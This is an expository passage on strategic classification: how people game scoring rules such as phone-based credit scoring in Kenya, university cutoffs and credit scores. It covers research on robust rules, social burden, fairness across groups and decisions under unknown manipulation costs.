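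As an illustration, suppose that a lender can use phone data and a repayment record. The phone data would show η perfectly if nobody gamed them, and people game them as in the simple case. Nobody can game the repayment record, but it contains a random error with a variance of 1. If the weights are a on the phone data and b on the record, the loss is

(1 − a − b)² + b² + a⁴

| Rule | Weight on phone data | Weight on repayment record | Loss |
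|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Best score from a bureau | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Commitment | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

The bureau's score achieves about 70% of the gain from commitment without any commitment by the lender. It gives less weight to the phone data and more to the repayment record than the fixed-point rule does, in proportions that leave the lender no reason to rescale the total. The repayment record also gains weight under full commitment, so Ball's conditions for reducing every weight do not hold in this example. It makes sense to shift weight from the phone data, which people can game, to the repayment record, which they can't.

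### Measuring gaming costs in Kenya

To choose weights this way, a lender has to know how easily people can change each measure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimated this in a field experiment in Kenya, then tested the resulting rules on the people subject to them. They believe they were the first to do this. Their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*.

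Lenders in Kenya offer small "digital credit" loans through phone apps and decide who gets them partly from how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding around the time of the experiment. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

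The researchers built a similar app, which recorded calls, texts, app use, battery levels and other behavior. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income or their score on an intelligence test. They planned to recruit about 1,200 people in Nairobi, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. The budget later grew, and Björkegren and colleagues reported 1,557 participants in their 2020 paper and again in the October 2025 version. Of these, 970 were still active in the first week of January 2020, when the last month of the experiment began.

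In the first phase, participants received a flat payment in some weeks, however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behavior. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a reward for one behavior, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent in the evening. A few of the rewards were negative. Because the researchers chose the amounts at random, they could attribute differences in behavior to the rewards.

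By assumption, the cost of changing a behavior rises with the square of the change. A person with gaming ability γ who gets b cents per action then performs bγ/c more actions, where c is the cost parameter for that behavior. Estimated c was 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A reward of one cent per action would therefore lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts in a week, but to make only two more calls and receive one more.

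These differences are plausible, since texts are cheap and a person cannot easily make others call. The individual estimates are imprecise, though. In a simple regression, the estimated effect on texts is 24.5 per US cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.1.

People also varied in gaming ability. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier to change their behavior, but observed characteristics like this left most of the variation unexplained. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming about twice as easy as a person at the 10th.

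### The robust rule and LASSO

Björkegren and colleagues used these estimates to choose a constant β₀ and weights β_k that minimise the average of

[y_i − β₀ − Σ_k β_k(x_ik + β_kγ_i/c_k)]²

plus a penalty that limits the number of features. Here y_i is what person i ought to receive, x_ik is that person's natural level of behavior k, and β_kγ_i/c_k is the predicted gaming. The method averages over many possible values of γ_i, because the lender will not know how good a particular applicant is at gaming. As in the simple case, each weight enters once through the rule and again through people's response to it. The result is a robust rule in the form of a commitment rule with estimated costs.

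They compared it with LASSO, a common form of linear regression that adds a penalty for large weights and drops the least useful features. The two rules for predicting income differed mainly in their treatment of texts:

| Behavior | LASSO, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Texts sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

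The robust rule cut the weight on calls, which are relatively hard to change, by only 13%, but it cut the weight on texts sent by 73%. It partly made up for this with a deduction for evening texts, which are a little harder to change than texts in general.

LASSO also reduces weights, but based on how well each feature predicts ungamed data, so it can favor a feature that is easy to game. Björkegren and colleagues simulated two behaviors, one of which was the better predictor but much easier to game. As they increased LASSO's penalty, it dropped the other behavior first, which left the rule entirely dependent on the easily gamed one. As gaming became easier, their own method shifted weight toward the behavior that was harder to game.

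Excluding the most gameable features is a cruder solution. It discards the information those features could still provide at a low weight, and sometimes leaves LASSO with no features predictive enough to use. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, the robust rule did better than LASSO rules restricted to behaviors that were hard to change.

### Why retraining can fail

Many companies deal with gaming by refitting their rules regularly, which works reasonably well in the simple case. Starting from a weight of 1, the lender moves to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and gradually settles at 0.68.

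If gaming is easy enough, however, the weight never settles. With m = 3, the lender ends up alternating between weights of 0.87 and 0.13. People game less when the weight is low, so the next round of data looks reliable and the lender raises the weight. People then game heavily, and the lender lowers it again. In years when the weight is 0.87, the loss is about 5.2, about five times what it would be if the lender ignored the data. A committed lender would choose a weight of one third every year and have a loss of 0.56. In this one-measure case, cycling begins once m exceeds 2.

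Björkegren and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three behaviors. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining then produced rules that alternated between relying heavily on the most gameable behavior and hardly using it, with errors in the thousands in the early rounds, even though each new rule fit its training data well. The robust rule had an error of 7.3 on the ungamed training data and 6.9 in use. The researchers designed this example to have severe gaming, so it does not predict how large the gap would be in any real system.

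They also simulated retraining with the costs they had estimated in Kenya. After about four rounds, the retrained rules performed nearly as well as the robust rule, but further rounds made them worse. The decline was small for income, but the rules for intelligence eventually performed worse than the original rule.

### The measured cost of disclosure

In the last phase of the experiment, participants received challenges, such as one that paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned either the LASSO rule or the robust rule, and randomly chose who would see the formula. Those who saw it also got a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn by behaving differently.

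The table gives the typical error in dollars, which is the square root of the average squared difference between what a rule paid and what it should have paid. Each figure combines all the characteristics the app tried to predict.

| Rule | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the LASSO rule by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it would raise the error by 9.3% relative to the secret LASSO rule, with a standard error of 4.2 points. These percentages come from the October 2025 version of the paper, and the errors in the August 2026 online appendix are the same. The 2020 paper put the 9.3% figure at about 8%. Disclosing the robust rule raises its error by 11% compared with keeping it secret.

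When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower (p = 0.021). For income alone, it was 5% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

When participants saw the formula, their behavior moved in the rewarded direction in 75% of the estimated effects, compared with 39% when the formula was secret, although few individual effects were statistically significant. Participants who didn't see it had to guess what a high earner's phone use looks like, and often guessed wrong. In the income challenge, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the LASSO rule rewarded.

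The comparison between the two public rules is more secure than the estimate of how much disclosure reduces accuracy. Some participants had earlier received rewards for the same behaviors that the final rules used, which could have taught them how to respond. When the researchers left these people out, the robust rule's error with disclosure was still 12% lower than LASSO's, at $4.11 against $4.68. But the secret LASSO rule's error was $5.12 among the remaining participants, so disclosure appeared to make LASSO *more* accurate. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of $0.45, and the difference is probably noise, but this check does not confirm the 23% estimate.

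The model was also much better at choosing a rule than at predicting LASSO's error. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed LASSO rule, far above the actual $4.64. For the disclosed robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that their method works by avoiding weights that invite severe gaming, and that it may not need precise estimates of manipulation costs.

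Differences in people's ability to game the rules mattered more than the average amount of gaming, as the theory implies. When the researchers removed the unexplained part of those differences from their model, it ranked the disclosed rules about as poorly as a model that assumed no gaming.

The experiment may overstate the average benefit of a robust rule, because the researchers chose which characteristics to predict partly by looking for cases where the LASSO and robust rules differed. They acknowledge that this tends to favor characteristics whose rules are sensitive to gaming. Phone use was also a weak predictor, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income. Paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about $3.60, almost the same as the LASSO rule's $3.57 on ungamed data. Because the rule had so little predictive power to lose, gaming could do much more harm to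 a more informative one.

With disclosure, participants earned less under the more accurate robust rule, an average of $3.54 a week compared with $3.96 under LASSO.

### Larger stakes and longer use

The average payment was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya ($4.80), and participants did not have to repay it. The incentives may therefore have been realistic for very small loans. But no challenge paid more than about $10, so the incentives were far weaker than those for someone seeking a mortgage, a job or a university place.

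In Frankel and Kartik's model, tripling the value of a decision to the people it affects has the same effect as tripling m. In the simple case, this lowers the best weight from 0.59 to one third and raises the smallest possible loss from 0.29 to 0.56. The 9.3% from Kenya therefore does not carry over to decisions with higher stakes, even if the model is right. An experiment with small rewards also cannot show whether the cost of gaming keeps rising with the square of the change when people have reason to make much larger changes.

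Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the final phase lasted about two months, during which the characteristics to predict changed. Participants had little time to experiment, compare notes or pay someone for help. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed several months and some money up front, an investment that is worthwhile only if the same rule stays in use. If people had a program that sent texts automatically, the estimated cost of a text would no longer apply to them. But some kinds of gaming could fade, because people may put up with a week of unnecessary phone calls but not a year of them.

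Secret rules would probably also become less accurate over time, since borrowers learn from who gets a loan and who doesn't. The experiment limited this kind of learning, and never gave people a secret challenge after showing them a formula for the same characteristic. If secret rules do lose accuracy this way, disclosing a rule reduces accuracy by less in the long run than the experiment suggests. The experiment also had only one organisation making payments, so it could not show whether a lender would keep a robust rule once competitors could put more weight on the same data.

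## Stricter cutoffs and what they cost qualified applicants

A decision-maker who must accept or reject people can respond to gaming by raising the cutoff instead of giving the score less weight. In the worked example, every applicant finds it worthwhile to add up to 20 points by gaming. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 70 removes every mistake, because qualified applicants add any points they need and everyone else gives up.

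However, raising the cutoff from 50 to 70 would not reduce total spending on gaming. At either cutoff, a fifth of applicants buy points, spending an average of half the value of admission each. The higher cutoff shifts all of this spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

| Cutoff | Unqualified people admitted, share of all applicants | Spending per applicant | Part spent by qualified people | Social burden |
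|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 70 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last column is twice the one before it because only half of applicants are qualified.

Now suppose that each point costs some applicants twice as much, or 1/10 of the value of admission. Reaching 70 would cost qualified members of this group an average of 0.4 times the value of admission. For the fifth of them with ability between 50 and 60, it would cost more than admission is worth, so they give up and the university wrongly rejects them.

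### Why accuracy and burden rise together

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule f as

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts | Y = 1 ]

where Y = 1 means that the person is qualified. For each qualified person, one finds the least costly way to be accepted, and then takes the average.

This measure counts what people would have to spend, whether or not they spend it. At a cutoff of 70, qualified people in the high-cost group spend only 0.1 each on average, because those who are shut out spend nothing. Average spending would therefore make this group look better off than everyone else, who spend 0.2.

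Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the naive one after people respond also has a higher social burden. Write ℓ(x) for the probability that someone with features x is qualified. The main assumption is that moving to features with the same or a lower ℓ is free, while moving to features with a higher ℓ has a cost, which is greater the lower a person's starting ℓ and the higher their final ℓ.

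1. Every rule is equivalent to a cutoff on ℓ. People who game their way in choose the accepted features with the lowest ℓ, because those cost least. If that lowest value is t, a rule that accepts everyone with ℓ of at least t lets in the same people at the same cost.
2. A more accurate rule must have a higher cutoff. The naive cutoff is ½, since people above it are more likely than not to be qualified. Lowering it would only let in more people below ½.
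3. Raising the cutoff never makes acceptance less costly for anyone, so the burden cannot fall.
4. If accuracy has changed, the higher cutoff must have excluded somebody. That person's cost of acceptance has gone from at most 1, the value of being accepted, to more than 1. Since everyone has some chance of being qualified, the average cost for qualified people has risen.

As the rule tightens from the naive cutoff to the commitment cutoff, everyone it newly excludes has an ℓ below ½. Accuracy therefore never falls in this range, and every gain in accuracy adds to the burden.

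The burden grows faster as the cutoff rises, though, because more qualified people are below it. If every point is equally hard to gain, raising the cutoff by one point adds the same burden for each of them. In the example, 2% of qualified people are below a cutoff of 51, and 40% are below a cutoff of 70. Moving the cutoff from 50 to 60 therefore removes half of the mistakes for a quarter of the burden of moving it to 70.

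### When the trade-off fails

This proof depends mainly on its assumption about costs, which implies that any two changes that make a person look equally promising cost the same. That is often false. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, point out that a student can raise an SAT score with a preparation course but can't change last year's grades. The student also can't get a higher SAT score for free by accepting a worse record of extracurricular activities. In the Kenyan experiment, sending more texts was far easier than making more calls.

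When features differ like this, a rule can become more accurate without burdening anyone. Suppose the university has an interview that nobody can game and that measures ability as well as the ungamed test does. If the university replaces the test with the interview and keeps the cutoff at 50, it makes no mistakes and the burden stays at zero. If the interview were noisy, some qualified people would fail it and could do nothing about it. Their cost of acceptance would be infinite, and so would the social burden, so the share of qualified people rejected would be a more useful measure.

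*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives an example with two features that people can change in any direction. After simulated people responded, a rule designed without accounting for gaming was 62.9% accurate, while one designed to account for it was 88.4% accurate but made all its mistakes on qualified people. The designer could then publish three possible rules and privately choose one to use. Cautious people changed their features only if they could satisfy all three. Accuracy rose to 99.2%, and the social burden was lower than under the single rule that accounted for gaming. Hikri and Rosenfeld constructed the data to make this possible, so the size of the improvement means little, but the example shows that the trade-off between accuracy and social burden is not universal.

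The worked example also violates the assumption, since a person with ability 70 is no more likely to be qualified than one with ability 50. The trade-off still holds in the example because a single scale determines both who is qualified and how hard it is to be accepted.

The theorem also treats every change as gaming. If applicants get from 50 to 70 by studying, they have learned something, and Milli and colleagues accept that the burden may then be justified. They prefer their measure to average net benefit because it doesn't assume that people respond optimally, but the trade-off holds for both measures. It does not hold for total spending, which in the example is the same at every cutoff from 50 to 70.

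### One cutoff for groups with different costs

If every change costs one group κ times as much as another, and qualified members of both have the same features, the difference between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden of the low-cost group. This difference therefore grows whenever the cutoff rises. In the example κ is 2, so the difference equals the low-cost group's burden, which is zero at a cutoff of 50, 0.05 at 60 and 0.2 at 70.

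Costs here include time and opportunity as well as money. Milli and colleagues cite universities that let new parents of either sex delay the decision on tenure, a permanent post, by a year. The policy widened the gap between men's and women's tenure rates. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, so men could spend more of the extra year on research.

A group can also carry a higher burden than another group with the same costs if its qualified members look less qualified. Suppose an employer treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. Careful applicants who are non-native speakers will still make some errors, so they start further below any cutoff. Milli and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on costs, this difference in burden also grows as the cutoff rises.

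Hu and colleagues study who gets wrongly accepted and rejected when both groups face the same rule. In the example, a cutoff of 70 sorts the low-cost group perfectly, and a cutoff of 60 sorts the high-cost group perfectly. A cutoff of 65 admits unqualified people from the low-cost group with ability between 45 and 50, and rejects qualified people from the high-cost group with ability between 50 and 55. Hu and colleagues prove that the errors never go the other way for any single score, or for several features if costs are linear. Neither result assumes that cost rises with the likelihood of being qualified.

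If the two groups are the same size, every cutoff from 60 to 70 misclassifies 5% of all applicants, so the university cannot use accuracy to choose between them. This depends on every point costing the same. If points cost more higher up the scale, the strictest cutoff in the range is the most accurate, and it errs only by rejecting qualified applicants from the high-cost group.

Qualified applicants from two groups can be accepted at the same rate and still bear different burdens. At a cutoff of 60, the university admits every qualified applicant, but the burden is 0.05 in the low-cost group and 0.1 in the other. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the same point about equality of opportunity, a common fairness standard that requires equal acceptance rates among the qualified.

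Separate cutoffs of 70 and 60 would remove every error, but law or policy often forbids treating groups differently. In the model in *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), publishing a fairness requirement can help the advantaged group game it, leaving a wider gap in acceptance rates than having no requirement would. Keeping the requirement secret leads to fewer acceptances of qualified people and more spending by both groups. Lv and colleagues propose publishing a list of possible requirements without revealing which one applies.

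### Subsidies that leave everyone worse off

An obvious remedy for unequal costs is to subsidise the people whose costs are higher. Suppose the university in the example has a cutoff of 60 and starts paying half of what the high-cost group spends on points. Both groups now pay 1/20 per point, so the university can raise the cutoff to 70 and make no mistakes.

Qualified people in the subsidised group still get in, but their average cost has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, because the higher cutoff adds more than the subsidy takes off. Qualified people in the low-cost group also have higher costs, some unqualified people lose their places, and only the university gains. If the cutoff had been 70 from the start, it would have shut out a fifth of the high-cost group's qualified members, and the same subsidy would have let them in.

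Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can leave members of the disadvantaged group worse off when the decision-maker chooses both the subsidy and the cutoff to serve its own interests. In their main example, on a scale of 0 to 100, the cutoff without a subsidy is 39.8. The decision-maker then pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cutoff to 54.6. Errors fall from 6.4% of all candidates to 2.4%, but all the remaining errors are rejections of qualified people from the subsidised group. Without the subsidy, no qualified members of that group were rejected. A member with a true score of 35 pays 0.99 to get in, compared with 0.47 without the subsidy.

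This is not inevitable. Hu and colleagues suggest a simple safeguard of offering the subsidy but classifying people as before. The decision-maker then gives up the extra accuracy that made the subsidy attractive, so this safeguard is more realistic for a public body than for a lender.

### Credit scores: data and assumptions

Milli and colleagues illustrate their theory with 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Borrowers typically need a score of 58 for a loan at the prime rate. They count as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the next 18 to 24 months.

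In the data, the probability of repayment rises with the score. But Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so any given cutoff would exclude a larger share of creditworthy Black borrowers.

Milli and colleagues assume the costs of raising a score rather than measuring them. They first assume that each point costs the same amount, and try several values for it. They then assume that a point costs Black borrowers more, reasoning that lower wages make it harder to pay down debt. In every version, the difference in burden between the groups widens as the cutoff rises.

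That result follows from the two score distributions and the assumption of a constant cost per point. The study has no data on how many borrowers raised their scores artificially, how they did it or what it cost them. It is good evidence about which group a stricter cutoff would affect more, but it cannot show how large the burden would be. The scores also include any gaming borrowers had already done to meet lenders' existing cutoffs, whereas the theory starts from ungamed features.

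### Whether the commitment cutoff is too strict

The cutoff of 70 is the most accurate if everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) call the assumption of full information "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because email providers and credit card companies don't publish full details of their defences. Brückner et al. prefer a Nash equilibrium, in which the two sides move at the same time and neither could do better by changing only its own move.

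For a cutoff rule, a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point. Milli and colleagues prove that the fixed-point cutoffs form a range with the commitment cutoff at the top. In the example, they run from 60 to 70. Below 60, most of the people who manipulate their scores to reach the cutoff are unqualified, so a university that refitted its rule would raise the cutoff. The burden at 60 is a quarter of the burden at 70, and Milli and colleagues see this reduction as a further argument for choosing a Nash equilibrium.

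Brückner and colleagues trained spam filters on old emails from four collections and tested them on later emails. Their Nash filters usually beat both ordinary filters and a filter designed for a worst-case spammer. One Nash filter was significantly better than the worst-case filter in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 3. This suggests that worst-case design is too pessimistic for spam. They did not test a commitment rule, so the results don't show whether it is too pessimistic as well. They accept that a commitment rule suits cases where the other side can learn the rule before acting, as applicants can when a university publishes its cutoff.

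Even people who know a rule may not respond perfectly. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) compare a broad class of assumptions about how people respond, all of which imply that nobody spends more than acceptance is worth to them. They prove that a decision-maker who assumes perfect responses will commit to a rule with the highest social burden of any assumption in the class.

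If people respond less than the designer expects, the strict cutoff can be less accurate as well as more burdensome. In the university example, a cutoff of 70 makes more mistakes than the naive cutoff of 50 whenever fewer than half of applicants buy points.

If people responded perfectly to a cutoff, there would also be a gap in the scores just below it and a cluster exactly at it. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that US credit scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp show no jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. But Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders use different cutoffs and other information. People who raise their scores without aiming at a particular number also leave no cluster, so the smooth distributions are better evidence against precise targeting than against gaming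 in general.

The outcome also depends on how quickly each side adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a decision-maker can become the follower in the game by changing how often it updates its rule, and that both sides sometimes prefer this. A spam filter that updates daily could work this way, but a university that has to announce its requirements a year in advance could not.

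### Cutoffs between the two extremes

Milli and colleagues argue that the right cutoff will usually lie between the naive cutoff and the commitment cutoff. One of their examples is an agency that uses an algorithm to distribute disaster aid. The qualified applicants are people in need, who may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict cutoff would be cruel, while a lenient one would let people who game the system use up scarce aid.

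The worked example shows what such a compromise depends on. Suppose a public authority counts the harm w from each wrong admission and the amount that qualified people spend, both in admission values. For a cutoff c between 50 and 70, the cost per applicant is

w(70 − c)/100 + (c − 50)²/4000

This is lowest at c = 50 + 20w, or at 70 if w is more than 1. If a wrong admission does half as much harm as admission is worth to an applicant, the best cutoff is 60.

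But if the authority also counts what unqualified people spend, total spending is 0.1 at every cutoff in the range, so 70 is best however small w is. The argument for an intermediate cutoff therefore depends on giving more weight to qualified people's costs. That seems reasonable, since they are spending to get something they already deserve, but it is a judgement about fairness, not a way to reduce total spending.

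Uncertainty about how people will respond is another reason to stay below the commitment cutoff, at least at first. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded advice in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Such knowledge takes time to spread, so Milli and colleagues suggest starting with the naive cutoff and raising it gradually.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that fixed cutoffs, wherever they are set, violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. If the chance of admission instead rises gradually with the score, applicants with nearly equal scores get nearly equal chances, but some decisions then depend on luck.

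### Eligibility for a treatment

The discussion so far has treated all wrong decisions of the same kind as equally harmful. But many public programmes help some people a great deal, make little difference to others and harm a few. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) studies cutoffs for such programmes, using the example of a subsidised credit-building scheme. Applicants can improve their credit records by becoming authorised users of somebody else's card, which may make them eligible without changing how the scheme would affect them.

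In Bong's model, an agency estimates each applicant's benefit from the programme and accepts those with an estimate of at least k. People in group z find it worthwhile to raise their estimate by up to ρ_z, so the agency treats everyone in the group with a true benefit of at least k − ρ_z. If ρ is the same for everyone, setting k = ρ treats exactly the people who would benefit. This is the same correction as raising the university's cutoff from 50 to 70.

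When ρ differs between groups, no single cutoff can do this. The lowest cutoff that guarantees nobody is harmed equals the largest ρ, which makes it hard for people in the other groups to qualify. The cutoff with the greatest total benefit is usually lower, because treating someone whom the programme harms only slightly reduces the total only slightly.

Weighing mistakes by their size can help choose between cutoffs with the same error rate. In the earlier example of two equal groups that can profitably add 20 and 10 points, every cutoff from 60 to 70 misclassifies 5% of applicants. If the benefit of admission is ability minus 50, the loss at a cutoff of 65 is half the loss at 60 or 70, because everyone misclassified at 65 has an ability within 5 points of 50, where the decision matters little.

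Bong simulated a programme for three groups that made up 60%, 25% and 15% of the population, with ρ equal to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35 respectively. Treating exactly the people who benefit would have produced an average benefit of about 0.298 per person.

| Aim of the cutoff | k | Average benefit | Loss from harmful treatment | Loss from missed treatment | Loss in the worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
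| None (naive) | 0 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.168 |
| Smallest loss in the worst-affected group | 0.625 | 0.277 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Greatest total benefit | 0.773 | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| No harmful treatment | 0.901 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| Separate cutoff for each group | varies | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.003 |

The naive cutoff loses almost half of the possible benefit, and any of the stricter cutoffs recovers most of that loss. The three common cutoffs above zero differ by less than 3% in average benefit, but the strictest of them causes nearly three times as large a loss in the worst-affected group as the most lenient. Under the strictest cutoff, people in the group with the highest gaming costs get treatment only if their true benefit is at least 0.55.

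An agency would also have to estimate ρ from how people respond. In a separate simulation, Bong compared a middle estimate of ρ with a cautious upper one. With the cautious estimate, the loss from harmful treatment fell from 0.0036 to 0.00036, but the loss from missed treatment rose from 0.0082 to 0.0155. Some harm remained because the agency also made errors in estimating who would benefit.

These figures leave out what applicants spend to become eligible. When everyone has the same ρ, k = ρ therefore counts as perfect in the model, even though people who would benefit only slightly must spend almost as much as the treatment is worth to them. An agency that counted those costs would choose a lower cutoff, even though some people would then receive treatment that harms them.

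## Rules for when the response is unknown

The cutoff of 70 works in the university example because the university knows that each point costs applicants 1/20 of the value of admission. With that knowledge, gaming need not reduce accuracy. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) proves this for scores that combine many features. If everyone can raise their score by the same known amount, raising the cutoff by that amount produces the same decisions the institution would have made without gaming.

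Institutions rarely know how people will respond to a rule. Some can measure the costs of manipulation first, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Kenya, or try a series of rules and observe the responses. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider cases where neither is possible. A financial regulator cannot keep replacing its rules, experimenting on pupils' exams may be unethical, and in environmental conservation a single bad round of experimentation could be very harmful.

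### How far a score can move

Suppose an institution adds up two features with weights w₁ and w₂, and that changing the features by v₁ and v₂ costs a person

√((k₁v₁)² + (k₂v₂)²)

where k₁ and k₂ are the unit costs. If acceptance is worth 1, the most a person can raise the score before gaming stops being worthwhile is

S = √((w₁/k₁)² + (w₂/k₂)²)

This quantity is a dual norm of the weights. With weights of 1 and unit costs of 1 and 4, S is √(1 + 1/16), or 1.03. If the first cost is actually 0.5, S is 2.02. If instead the second cost is actually 2, S is only 1.12. Because the formula divides by the costs, errors in the costs of the features that are easiest to change matter most.

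An institution that would use a cutoff of 0 on ungamed scores should use a cutoff of S once people respond. If it misjudges the cost of manipulation, it will set the wrong cutoff.

### How a small error can ruin a perfect rule

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that any error in the assumed costs, however small, can ruin a rule that would have been perfect if the assumption had been right. Their proof constructs a population for which this happens.

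In the two-feature example, suppose that every qualified person has an ungamed score of 0.1 and every unqualified person has an ungamed score of −0.1. An institution that believes S is 1.03 sets its cutoff at 1.03. If it is right, the qualified can reach the cutoff, the unqualified cannot, and it makes no mistakes. But if S is really 2.02, the unqualified can reach 1.92, so the institution accepts them all. If it instead sets the cutoff at 2.02 when S is 1.03, the qualified can reach only 1.13, so it rejects them all. A smaller error in the estimated costs of manipulation can cause the same failures if the two groups' scores are closer together.

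The population in this construction is chosen after the error, so that everyone is closer to the boundary than the size of the error. The construction therefore rules out any guarantee that would hold for every population, but it doesn't imply that small errors do much damage in ordinary data. In the university example, ability is evenly spread. If the university expects applicants to add up to 20 points when they can really add 22, it will wrongly admit those with ability between 48 and 50, who are 2% of applicants.

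Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also study a more natural case, in which qualified and unqualified people are equally common and their features follow normal distributions. The error rate then rises by

Φ(m) − ½[Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the distance from each group's average score to the best cutoff, and e is the error in S, both in standard deviations. Suppose that ungamed scores in the two-feature example have a standard deviation of 1 and average 2 for qualified people and −2 for unqualified people. With the right costs, the institution misclassifies 2.3% of people. If the first cost is 0.9 instead of 1, the error rate is still 2.3% after rounding. If it is 0.5, the error rate is 7.8%.

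So a 10% error is harmless here, but an error by a factor of two more than triples the mistakes. Scores that use many features can be more sensitive to such errors. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's illustrations, the extra error approaches one half as the number of features grows, which would make the rule no better than chance.

### The minimax rule

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the institution list all the manipulation costs it considers plausible and choose the minimax rule, which has the smallest maximum loss across that list.

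Suppose the institution knows only that the first cost is between 0.5 and 1, so that S is between 1.03 and 2.02. If it keeps both weights at 1, the normal distributions above give these error rates:

| Cutoff | Errors if S is 1.03 | Errors if S is 2.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| 1.52 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2.02 | 7.8% | 2.3% |

The minimax cutoff is the middle one. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that "intentionally conservative" guesses can fail too, so the strictest cutoff is not necessarily the safest. A high cutoff depends on qualified people raising their scores to meet it, and many will not if doing so is harder than the institution assumed. With a cutoff of 2.02 and an S of 1.03, the institution rejects 15.5% of qualified people instead of 2.3%.

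The institution can also change the weights. With a weight of 1 on each feature, gaming the first could raise a person's score by 2, while gaming the second could raise it by only 0.25. If the two features are independent and equally informative, cutting the first weight to about 0.7 and adjusting the cutoff to match lowers the worst-case error from 3.6% to 3.3%.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method finds such weights by adding a penalty proportional to S to the loss. They need the penalty partly because their loss, which counts near misses as well as mistakes, treats everyone's score as if it had risen by S. The loss on qualified people therefore falls as S grows, and a search for the best weights can get stuck at a poor solution. The penalty removes this problem, whatever the costs are, if it multiplies S by at least the share of people who are qualified. An ordinary statistical penalty ignores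 costs, so it would have to be large enough for the most easily changed feature and would then shrink all the other weights far too much.

The search alternates between finding the plausible costs that give the highest loss for the current weights and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss under those costs. The first step is quick because the loss depends on the costs only through S.

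The guarantee holds only if the true costs are on the list. A longer list is more likely to include them but also makes the worst case worse. The work is entirely theoretical, so it provides no evidence about how well institutions can draw up such a list.

### When a rule changes future costs

The costs of gaming may also depend on the rule. When American colleges stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a university that accounts for such effects.

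The university chooses how to weigh SAT scores and extracurricular activities in two successive years. It knows this year's gaming costs, but only that next year's will fall within a range that depends on this year's weights. It will learn next year's costs before it chooses next year's weights. It picks this year's weights to minimise this year's loss plus the worst loss it could face next year.

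Alhanouti and colleagues simulated 10,000 applicants using real distributions of SAT scores and activities and compared this rule with one that ignores its effect on future costs. The table gives averages per 100 applicants in each year.

| | Ignores future costs | Anticipates future costs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Errors, second year | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Unqualified people who game, total for both years | 41.1 | 15.7 |
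| Qualified people who game, total for both years | 11.0 | 23.7 |

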